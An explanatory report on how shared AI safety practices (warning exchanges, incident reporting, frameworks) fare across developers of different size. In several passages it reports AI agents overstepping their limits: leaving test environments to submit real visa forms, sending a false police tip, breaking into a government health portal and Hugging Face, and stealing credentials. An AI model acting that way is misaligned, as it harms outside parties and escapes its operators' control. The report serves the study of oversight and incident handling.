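# Which shared AI safety practices work across organisations of differing size and power

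## What shared safety practices are and how to tell whether they work

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) do much of their safety work alone, such as testing their models and deciding when to release them. A *shared safety practice* is a safety activity that needs two or more organisations to take part or to follow a common procedure. For example, rival companies might warn each other about a new kind of attack, or all report their accidents in the same way. Such practices drew wide attention in 2026, when developers disclosed many cases of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using websites, code and other tools) acting outside their instructions.

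A practice that works well at one developer may fail at another. The difference could come from the companies' funding, market position or leadership, or from the practice itself, if its designers had only one kind of company in mind. These causes are hard to tell apart, partly because people use "works" to mean several different things.

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted limits. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a mild one that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed in October 2026. Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead, filing 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed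 none of them, but the event still counts as an incident because the model left the practice environment. A *near miss* is an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not, such as an agent stealing a password that turns out to have expired.

### Four kinds of shared practice

In an exchange of warnings, developers tell one another about attacks, weaknesses and dangerous capabilities they have found, so that others can protect their own models. The main channel is the *Frontier Model Forum*, an industry body of six large developers. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), listed them in June testimony as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

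A developer files an incident report to tell a government or the public that something has gone wrong. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), warnings are shared continually and in all directions, while an incident report follows a particular event and usually goes one way, from company to authority.

In *cross-testing*, two developers run their own safety tests on each other's models. Elon Musk, who heads the developer xAI, proposed in September 2026 that competing companies do this before each release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

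The last family is independent evaluation, in which an outside organisation, the *independent evaluator*, tests a developer's models or examines its safeguards. An *embedded evaluator* does this with staff who work inside the developer and have nearly the same access as an employee.

### How developers differ

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. Google is a very large frontier developer with many other businesses, while Anthropic specialises in AI. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure.

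Mistral, a French company, is a mid-sized *open-weight developer*. It publishes its models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so others can run and change the models outside its control. Mistral announced in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* that investors had put in €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. It trained its Large 4 model for two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors, according to StartupCafe's *Startup-ul francez Mistral lansează un nou model de inteligenţă artificială*, and published the weights in October, as Stanciuc reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

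Arcee AI, a US start-up with about 30 employees, is at the small end. It trained its open model Trinity Large on 2,048 chips, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΗΠΑ εναντίον Κίνας* (2026). The model cost about $20 million, and investors now value the company at more than $1 billion, as Dina wrote in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (2026).

Organisations differ most obviously in staff, computing power and money. Anthropic's computing bill for those six months was roughly 450 times what Arcee spent on its model, though this slightly overstates the gap because Anthropic's bill includes running models for customers. How heavily a shared practice weighs on a small organisation depends on how much of the work stays the same whatever the organisation's size. If keeping a proper incident record and answering evaluators' questions took ten people, it would occupy a third of Arcee's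 staff but hardly affect a company of Google's size.

Market position affects how much a developer gives up by adopting a shared practice, and sometimes whether it can adopt the practice at all. A leader that pauses for an outside test gives up some of its lead. A challenger may have less time to spare. Arcee bet much of its remaining cash on a single 33-day training run, according to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*. Openness affects what a developer can monitor. A company that runs its model on its own servers can search its records for misbehaviour months later. Mistral and Arcee have no such records for copies that other people run on their own machines, so they could not comply with a rule that every developer must log all incidents.

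Dependence on larger partners is also a problem, and not only for small firms. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. They and Microsoft also rent it computing power, resell its models and compete with it, and cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. All three companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum with Anthropic, so when Anthropic shares a weakness in Claude there, it is telling its suppliers, resellers and rivals. That may make it more careful about what it shares, or it may make little difference, since these companies already know one another's business well. The Forum allows members to use what they receive only for safety and security, which suggests that its designers took this concern seriously.

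Leadership is about who can delay a release and what those people gain or lose by doing so. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that an independent body elects a majority of Anthropic's board. But the seven founders share control of 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and each intends to sell about $250 million of stock when the company lists, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Delay can be expensive even for a wealthy company. Anthropic has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for computing capacity, much of it payable whether or not it uses the capacity, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that misjudging growth by a year could bankrupt the company. A developer can settle some decisions in advance in a *safety framework*, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it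 finds them, but someone still has to uphold the policy when a launch is due.

### Adoption, implementation and effect

A shared safety practice can succeed at three levels. *Adoption* means that a company signs up to the practice, *implementation* means that it does the work, and *effect* means that harm or risk falls as a result. An incident log at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is an example of how much success can differ between these levels.

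On 16 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents and began to introduce a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). This counts as adoption, but nobody outside the company could yet know whether staff would use the process.

Implementation would mean staff record what happens, including near misses, and follow up on each entry. Three US agencies published voluntary guidance in October that gives a fair idea of the work involved. As Hoefer describes it, a developer should preserve the evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, keep logs that resist tampering, find the root cause and strengthen its controls before the system runs again. Outsiders can see little of this, but they can often learn when the event happened, when the company noticed and when it told those affected.

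One of OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health statistics portal in June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* reports that OpenAI identified the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, by an e-mail to a public mailbox. This all happened before the new process, so it provides a baseline for OpenAI. If staff are really using the log, OpenAI should detect later incidents faster and report them sooner after detection. The dates also help to show which step was slow. An Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and most of the delay was in detection, because the company noticed only in late September and told the police in early October.

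Even if OpenAI's gaps shrink to a few days, the log might still have no effect, because a prompt and complete record can go unread. To have an effect, the entries must lead engineers to change something, and that kind of failure must then become rarer for the same amount of agent work, or do less damage. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, finds that existing legal regimes also do not reliably lead anyone to use incidents to improve safety across the industry.

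Membership of an information-sharing forum shows very little on its own about whether a company shares information, though the two are easy to confuse. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked the public documents of 16 companies that had made safety promises to the US government. All 16 belonged to such a forum, but the researchers found evidence for only seven that a forum passed on information about risks. They counted only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, so some of the other nine may share more than they publish.

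The Frontier Model Forum has got further. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that all its members signed an agreement to share information. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* later reported that they had exchanged information about security weaknesses and collections of jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards). The Forum's 2026 brief adds that the sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms. This claim of effect may well be true, but it comes from the participants, and the brief doesn't describe the improvements or give figures for them.

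### Why a rising count of reports is ambiguous

The obvious way to measure effect is to count incident reports and see whether the number falls. Unfortunately the number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = incidents × share detected × share disclosed

A hypothetical developer has 100 incidents in a year. It detects 20% of them and discloses half of those, which makes 10 reports. The next year it improves its controls and has only 60 incidents, but it also searches harder and becomes more open. It detects 50% of the incidents and discloses 80% of those, which makes 24 reports. Incidents fell by 40% while reports more than doubled, so a journalist or regulator who saw only the reports would conclude that the developer had become more dangerous.

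Hospitals have long had this problem. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, studied England's national reporting system, which received 66,931 reports from acute hospitals between 2003 and 2005 and 1,093,091 in 2013 alone. Care is very unlikely to have become that much more dangerous in a decade, and the researchers attribute the growth to official emphasis on safety and to staff being willing to report.

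Howell and colleagues also compared hospitals with one another, using data for 2011. Reporting rates had no significant link with death rates or number of beds. Hospitals where more staff said they had recently seen an incident did not report more. Hospitals did report more where staff said that the hospital encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26) and less where staff said that it punished the people involved (−0.18). These correlations are weak and leave most of the variation unexplained, but they suggest that reporting rates reflect staff's willingness to report more than how dangerous a hospital is. Howell and colleagues advise against using reporting rates to judge a hospital's safety. A later paper, *Getting the whole story*, takes much the same view of incident reports in health care generally.

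AI developers' disclosures in 2026 have the same weakness. After its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI searched 50 petabytes of old data, using AI to pick out material for people to check, and found the Australian breach. A company that never ran such a search would have had one fewer incident to disclose, but would have been no safer. The number of disclosed incidents also depends on how they are defined. Under the US guidance, an agent's serious breach of its operator's controls counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, so a developer that adopts the definition may report more events than before.

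A *safe harbour* is a legal promise that, within stated limits, information someone reports in good faith will not be used against them. GovAI recommends that governments try one. If it works, reports should rise, at least at first.

Interpreting an incident count requires some idea of the other two quantities. A company can roughly estimate the share of incidents it detects by planting known events in its own logs and seeing how many its monitors catch. Outsiders can track how often somebody else discovers an incident before the developer does. A count also needs a denominator, such as the number of tasks that agents carried out, because a company that runs ten times as many agents will probably have more incidents even if each agent is just as safe.

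### Selection effects

Even with a perfect count, comparing companies that take part in a practice with companies that do not can mislead, because the two groups may have differed before any company joined. Such a difference is called a *selection effect*, and joining cannot have caused it.

In a hypothetical example, ten of twenty developers join a scheme for sharing warnings. The invented figures below show serious incidents per million agent tasks, measured equally well at all twenty.

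| | Year before | Year after, if the exchange does nothing | Year after, if the exchange helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten members | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Ten non-members | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

In the middle column of results, the exchange has no effect. Members had 3 incidents per million tasks against 7.5 for non-members, which is 60% fewer, but they also had 60% fewer the year before, when there was no exchange. Both groups then improved by a quarter, perhaps because everyone bought better monitoring software. Looking only at the later figures would lead someone to conclude wrongly that membership prevents 60% of incidents. In the right-hand column, the exchange does help. Without it, members would have improved by a quarter, from 4 to 3, as non-members did. They reached 2, so the exchange prevented one incident per million tasks, which is worth having but much less than the gap of 5.5 between the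 groups.

Something like this probably explains part of Wang and colleagues' finding that members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher on the White House promises than other companies did, and early signatories higher than late ones. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better. Some of the Forum members' advantage also comes from the scoring, because companies earned the point for sharing risk information largely by belonging to the Forum. Membership may still have a real effect, since the Forum publishes technical reports meant partly to help companies keep such promises. But scores from a single point in time cannot separate such an effect from practices companies already had, and Wang and colleagues recommend that companies show whether they changed their practices because of a commitment.

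Records from before and after joining, for both members and non-members, would help most. They need to cover several years, because a company may join just after hiring a large safety team and would have improved anyway. The evidence is stronger if companies don't decide for themselves whether and when to join. For example, a law might require every developer above a certain size to join, so that researchers could compare firms just above and just below the threshold, or an evaluator with too few staff might choose at random which companies to visit first. Someone other than the members should count the incidents, because joining may make a company more willing to report them. If non-members also learn of the warnings, they become safer too, and the comparison will understate the exchange's benefit.

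The small number of developers is a harder problem to solve. Howell and colleagues studied 148 hospital trusts, but the Frontier Model Forum has only six members, so one bad year at one of them could hide any effect of the practice.

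## Which companies adopt which practices

Adoption is the easiest of the three levels to observe, because companies tend to announce what they have signed. It is harder to see what they do afterwards. Several research groups have tried to find out by scoring companies on what they publish. Wang and colleagues' study of the White House promises is the most detailed. Its evidence stops at the end of 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to which companies are careful today. But the researchers released every judgement they made, so others can test explanations for the pattern they found.

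### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the US government in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models in search of weaknesses (*red-teaming*), to share information about risks, to protect their model weights from theft, and to reward outsiders who report flaws.

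Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each company and indicator, two researchers separately judged whether the company's public documents showed it had done what it promised. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording. For example, the companies had promised to protect children without defining what would count. Meta received the point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

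The average company scored 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13.3%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, and the ten other companies averaged 40.7%. The lowest-scoring members, Amazon and Meta, each scored 66.7%, above the highest-scoring non-member, IBM, at 53.3%.

All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell them. Only half earned any points for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and only Anthropic gave evidence of a programme for catching insiders who might leak or steal its model. Adoption varied just as widely across the four indicators on sharing information.

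| Indicator | Companies with evidence | What usually earned the point |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 (100%) | Membership of a consortium set up by a US government agency |
| Shares non-public information with other companies | 9 (56.3%) | Membership of the Frontier Model Forum |
| Its forum shares information about risks | 7 (43.8%) | Membership of the Frontier Model Forum |
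| Shares non-public information with government | 2 (12.5%) | An agreement that lets the US AI Safety Institute test the company's models |

The two companies in the last row are OpenAI and Anthropic. The drop in the number of companies is unsurprising, because joining a consortium commits a company to very little, while a government tester may find something that delays a launch. Companies also interpreted their promises in their own ways. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure, and Meta earned its points in other ways.

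Some of the low scores may reflect a lack of disclosure, since only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Anthropic, by contrast, has a web page that lists what it has done on each of its commitments, which must make it easier to score.

### Membership, early signing and size

Forum members scored higher on keeping their promises, but membership may not be the reason, because the six members are also six of the seven companies that signed first. The seventh, Inflection, stayed outside the Forum and scored 36.7%, about the same as the weaker late signatories. That could mean that membership matters and early signing does not, but Inflection is only one company and may have scored badly for other reasons.

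Amazon and Meta joined the Forum only in May 2024, seven months before the evidence cutoff. In this small comparison, both scored 66.7%, while the four founding members averaged 78.3%. Companies may improve the longer they belong, or the most careful companies may have been the ones that founded the Forum.

Members earned points on two indicators largely for belonging to the Forum, but those points explain little of their lead. Without these indicators, members average 73% and the others 42%, so the gap shrinks only from 34 percentage points to about 30. The gap also appears in red-teaming and public reporting.

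Size only partly explains the scores. Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, came last. It signed a year after the first group and had only five months to produce evidence, which may partly explain its low score, but Nvidia and Salesforce signed in 2023 and reached only 50%. Companies also didn't need to be very large to score well. Anthropic scored 80.0%, higher than Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which are all many times its size. But Anthropic was not a small company, and the smaller developers in the study scored much lower, with Cohere at 43.3% and Inflection and Stability AI both at 36.7%. Their scores don't suggest that a start-up would find these commitments easy.

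Some of the commitments didn't apply to the companies that made them. Half of the 16 companies had no models that produce sound or images, so they could not watermark such output (mark it so that others can tell a machine made it). Wang and colleagues automatically gave each of them all four watermarking points. Palantir received these and three more automatic points for protecting model weights, because as far as the researchers knew it was not developing frontier models. These seven points made up half of its total of 14. Without the indicators that did not apply, Palantir's score would fall from 46.7% to 30%, while Anthropic's, which also included the automatic watermarking points, would fall from 80% to 77%. Most of the companies with automatic points were outside the Forum, so these points probably made the gap between members and non-members look smaller than it was.

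Palantir's automatic full marks also explain why the paper's average score for protecting model weights is 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results. On either figure, this commitment had the least public evidence. The text also wrongly lists Palantir and Scale AI at 36.7%. The detailed score sheet has them at 46.7% and 40%, and only those figures fit the published averages. Adobe's score of 36.7% is correct.

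Wang and colleagues recommend that governments tailor commitments to individual companies or to their roles in the industry. This is reasonable, because a company that signs a commitment it has no way to apply increases the number of signatories without changing anything.

### Who has published a safety framework

In a later set of promises, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks, and four more have since joined. Adoption is easier to count here because there is less room for dispute over whether a company has a framework on its website than over whether it "protects children".

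Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The twelve included all six Forum members and six of the 14 other signatories: Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. A companion list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Of the remaining two, IBM had summarised its existing governance and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

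The frameworks differ a good deal in content. METR checked each one for nine elements, such as the level of dangerous capability that requires new protections and the conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. The totals below add up its findings for each company.

| Elements present, out of nine | Developers |
|---|---|
| 9 | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
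| 8 | Amazon |
| 7 | Magic |
| 6 | xAI |
| 5 | Naver, Nvidia |
| 4 | Cohere |

Forum members again do well, but G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates outside the Forum, has all nine elements. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, has more of them than Nvidia. A company evidently does not need to be huge to write a thorough framework, but it may need to be to carry one out, because that involves repeated testing and strong computer security. METR compared only the documents. Only seven frameworks had a plan to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, making it the element most often missing. Without such a plan, a company could test a model half-heartedly and conclude that it was safe.

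None of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai) had published a framework. Zhipu and Mistral still had not done so by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Two other large Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed and have no framework. Chinese companies may still do safety work without one, since they operate under binding national laws and technical standards. The Future of Life Institute gave its graders a guide to those rules so that they would not judge every company by the Western habit of publishing voluntary policies. Even so, the graders criticised Zhipu for leaving its strategy on the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance.

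Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral are all known for open-weight models. An open-weight developer can still write a framework. Meta published one containing all nine elements when its main model was open-weight. But many of the protections in these frameworks limit who can use a model and how, and a developer cannot impose those limits on copies that other people run.

A company can also lack a framework without breaking its pledge. The pledge, as reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, concerns models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a developer some way behind the leaders could reasonably argue that it has no such model yet. Smaller companies can therefore sign with little immediate obligation, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company is waiting for the pledge to apply or has forgotten about it.

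From 2026 onwards, the number of published frameworks will be harder to interpret as a sign of goodwill, because California now requires every large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with one. If the number rises, some companies will have published because the law required it. That may be a better outcome than relying on volunteers.

### What newer scores add

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies in the summer of 2026. It gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, and seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. The experts decided how much each indicator mattered. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba got a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

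These grades give a rough indication of how far companies follow through after signing the Seoul commitments. Seven of the nine graded companies had signed, and five of those seven had published a framework. The Future of Life Institute lists only two, Anthropic and Meta, as having put most of their framework into practice, and its source for Anthropic is the company's own answer to a survey.

The institute sent all nine companies a survey of 35 questions, and five replied: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. These five also ranked highest. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it, but replying can also raise a company's grade, because it gives the graders more to reward and is itself one of the 37 indicators.

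xAI and Meta make the problem plain. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) described xAI's framework as substantially implemented and the state of Meta's as unclear. In 2026 xAI failed to return the survey for the first time, and its entry changed to "in progress". Meta did return it, and its entry changed to substantially implemented. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Both companies may really have changed, and the graders had other complaints about xAI, including the lack of any sign of a meaningful safety team. But it is unlikely that xAI undid its own framework in half a year. At least some of the movement probably comes from who filled in the form.

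The other broad comparison, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), measures openness in general. It scored 13 developers of *foundation models* (large general-purpose models on which others build products) on 100 indicators, covering topics such as training data, computing power, risk testing and how people use the model. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14.

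Wan and colleagues scored five of the Forum's members, and all five landed in the middle group, which averaged 36. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs scored highest. All three sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask for more documentation than consumers do. Writer and AI21 Labs are also far smaller than Google or Amazon, so a company doesn't need a large staff to score well.

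Open-weight developers scored higher than closed ones on average, but their scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, whereas DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Outsiders can run and study a model once its weights are published, but they can't learn from the weights what data went into it or how the company tested it.

Cooperation also affects these scores. According to *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), a page from Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, seven companies wrote their own transparency reports and the index team compiled the other six from public material. The top three all wrote their own, and the bottom three (Mistral, Midjourney and xAI) did not. Anthropic sent no report, yet it disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI did and more, so good public documents can evidently make up for not submitting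 a report.

The average had been 58 in 2024. Some companies became more secretive over the following year, but the test also changed. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meanwhile, the team changed the indicators and added companies that it had never scored before. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that several indicators also became harder to satisfy. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, while Amazon lost two. A harder test alone would not obviously produce such different losses, so Meta and Mistral probably disclosed less, though the scores can't show how much less.

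### Where the rankings agree

The table below gives scores for the companies that appear in at least two of these comparisons. A dash means the researchers did not score the company.

| Company | White House score, end of 2024 | Safety framework published | Transparency group, December 2025 | Safety grade, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | Middle | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | Middle | C+ |
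| Google | 77% | Yes | Middle | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes | – | – |
| Amazon | 67% | Yes | Middle | – |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | Middle | D+ |
| IBM | 53% | No | Top | – |
| Nvidia | 50% | Yes | – | – |
| Cohere | 43% | Yes | – | – |
| Inflection | 37% | No | – | – |
| Z.ai | – | No | – | D− |
| Alibaba | – | No | Middle | D− |
| xAI | – | Yes | Bottom | F |
| DeepSeek | – | No | Middle | F |
| Mistral | – | No | Bottom | F |

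OpenAI, Anthropic and Google score higher than Meta in both the White House study and the 2026 grades, and xAI and Mistral score poorly in every assessment that includes them. These results are fairly consistent given that the researchers used different indicators at different times, but the scores rest partly on the same documents, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. In the 2026 grades alone, a company that publishes a safety framework gets credit for it more than once.

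IBM, DeepSeek and Alibaba fit the pattern least well. IBM is the most transparent developer in the comparison but has no framework for severe risks. DeepSeek and Alibaba are in the same transparency group as OpenAI but far below it on safety. A company can explain how a model was built without preparing for its most dangerous uses, or do the reverse.

Company size doesn't explain the newer results either. Alibaba is far larger than Anthropic, and xAI has enough money and computing power to train frontier models. Forum members still get better safety grades, but all four graded members are also leading US developers that receive a lot of public attention, so it's unclear which of these explains the grades. xAI is also a leading US developer, and it failed, which suggests that even with attention and resources, a company's leaders have plenty of room to decide how much of this work to do. Wan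 and colleagues reach a similar view about transparency, that scores differ mostly because of how much priority each company gives it.

Signing more pledges does not reliably indicate better safety practices either. Meta declined to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI but finished fourth in the 2026 grades, while Mistral signed it and finished last. Pledges also do not always last. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development.

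None of these scores measures whether harm fell. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it, and that they rarely disclose enough for it to assess how well they protect their model weights. It also stopped collecting evidence a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI led the index's section on assessing risks, but that didn't guarantee it could contain its own agents.

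Most small start-ups, including Arcee AI, appear in none of the four comparisons because the researchers chose companies that had signed a prominent pledge or built a prominent model. Magic, Writer and AI21 Labs show that a smaller company can publish a framework or a detailed report, but they may be unusual. Nobody has counted the small developers that considered these practices and found them too expensive.

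## How companies exchange warnings with one another

Two information exchanges now deal specifically with AI. One is a confidential arrangement among the six large developers in the Frontier Model Forum. The other, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), is a draft scheme from August 2026 for organisations of every size. They have nearly opposite membership rules, which affect both who will share warnings and who will receive them.

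### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In July 2023, the founders of the Frontier Model Forum gave it the job of setting up trusted channels for safety information. The Forum began with information that was easy to share because the companies were publishing it anyway. It made sure that researchers at other member companies heard about several jailbreaks published by Anthropic and OpenAI's reports on threats it had found. The Forum also spent about a year with its members' experts and lawyers working out what else they could share, and all the members signed the resulting agreement in March 2025. Sharing under the agreement is voluntary, and only members can take part.

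A warning must fall into one of three categories. The first is vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a model that someone could exploit. These include jailbreaks and *data poisoning*, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the data a model learns from. The second is threats, which are attempts to access or tamper with a model without permission. A company might name a hacking group, describe its method, or share technical traces that other companies can look for in their own logs. The third is capabilities of concern, which are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or acting on its own.

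A company reveals more about itself in some kinds of warning than in others. It can describe a hacking group without disclosing much about its own model. If it reports a jailbreak, it admits a flaw, though rivals' models may well have the same one. A warning about a new capability can be the most sensitive, because competitors learn from it how far the company's research has got, perhaps months before launch.

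None of the categories is designed for a company's own accidents. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI could have reported their hacking ability as a capability of concern. But other developers probably most needed an account of how the test environment failed, and it's unclear whether the agreement covers that.

The Frontier Model Forum has described only in outline how a warning travels between members. If Google found a way of phrasing questions that made its model explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, it would first decide whether the finding fits a category and whether to share it. Any warning it shared would go confidentially to the teams at other members who build defences against that kind of attack. Those teams could try the questions on their own models, add them to their safety tests and watch for users who ask them. They could also produce new training data from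 the warning, but only to close a known safety gap. The Forum lists nine permitted uses of this kind, and a member may not use the warning for anything else, such as making its model better at biology in general.

These limits should reassure a company considering sharing a warning, but they would be hard to enforce. If a rival's researchers learn that a capability is possible, they can't forget it when they plan their next model, and the sender could not easily tell whether they had used the knowledge. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect members' intellectual property and comply with competition law. It has not said publicly whether a sender can stay anonymous, how quickly members should pass on a warning, or what happens to a member that misuses one.

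The Forum also keeps the exchange separate from legal reporting duties. It argues that companies would share less if merely warning their peers could trigger a duty to report to a regulator. Frontier Model Forum slides from May 2026 state that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting. The separation probably makes members more candid, but it also means regulators may not learn what all six companies already know.

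### What outsiders can check

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members shared information about weaknesses and jailbreaks and also used the exchange to write guidance on *dual-use* prompts, which are requests that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose, such as a question about how a virus spreads. The guidance covers biology and cybersecurity and comes with datasets for testing models.

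Outsiders can confirm that the agreement exists, who signed it and what it covers. They could also check the guidance on dual-use prompts if the Forum published it, but the Forum considers some of its material too sensitive to release. For the rest, outsiders have to rely on the members' word. The February update doesn't give figures for how many warnings the members sent or how quickly anyone acted on them. Two companies could have sent nearly all the warnings while the other four mostly received them. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a congressional subcommittee in June that the Forum had successfully established its sharing mechanism, but he referred to the same update for details.

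The Forum could publish more without revealing anything useful to an attacker, such as the number of warnings in each category, the number of members that sent at least one, and the typical time between a warning and the first fix. Outside researchers could also report a new jailbreak to one member and measure how long it kept working on the other five members' models and on those of similar companies outside the Forum. If the members' models became resistant sooner than the outside companies' models across many such tests, the exchange would be a likely reason, although members might also have better safety teams.

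### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that builds and shares security tools, launched on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The alliance began with about two dozen members and had more than 120 a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting of the SAFE guidelines. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, published the draft for comment on 4 August.

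SAFE mostly covers a company's own failures. Under the draft described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), participants would report an AI system that accessed someone else's system without authorisation, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator began to suspect that it had no permission. They would also report some near misses. Participants would have to keep the evidence, including the prompts, the record of what the agent did, and the permissions and credentials it held.

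Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," so a company would have to report an agent that attacked a real system even if the agent believed it was in a simulation. This matters because several of the incidents in 2026 began in tests that turned out to be connected to the real internet.

A participant would have to tell affected organisations as soon as possible and, as Cybersecurity Dive reports, notify customers of a credible exposure of their data within 72 hours. It would also have to send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevented it, and report on its fixes within 90 days. Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to tell the Australian government about the health portal breach much sooner than it did.

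Figures from Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, could serve as a baseline. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that Manifold listed 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents did harm that their operators had not intended. The median time from the agent's first action to a company's disclosure was 70 days. SAFE's deadlines could shorten only part of that delay, because a company can't report an incident before it notices it. Companies fully explained the root cause in only 24% of the incidents and gave the exact model and version in only 12%, so another company using the same model often couldn't tell whether it had the same problem.

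Security specialists disagree about how far existing practice can fill the gap. Software companies already publish known flaws in a shared catalogue of *common vulnerabilities and exposures* (CVEs), each with its own identifier. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti told IT Brew that this catalogue, though imperfect, is a decent guide to what a disclosure about an agent should achieve. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs is more doubtful. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, he points out that when a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have had, there may be no patch or identifier to publish. An agent may also behave differently the next time. Krell expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news.

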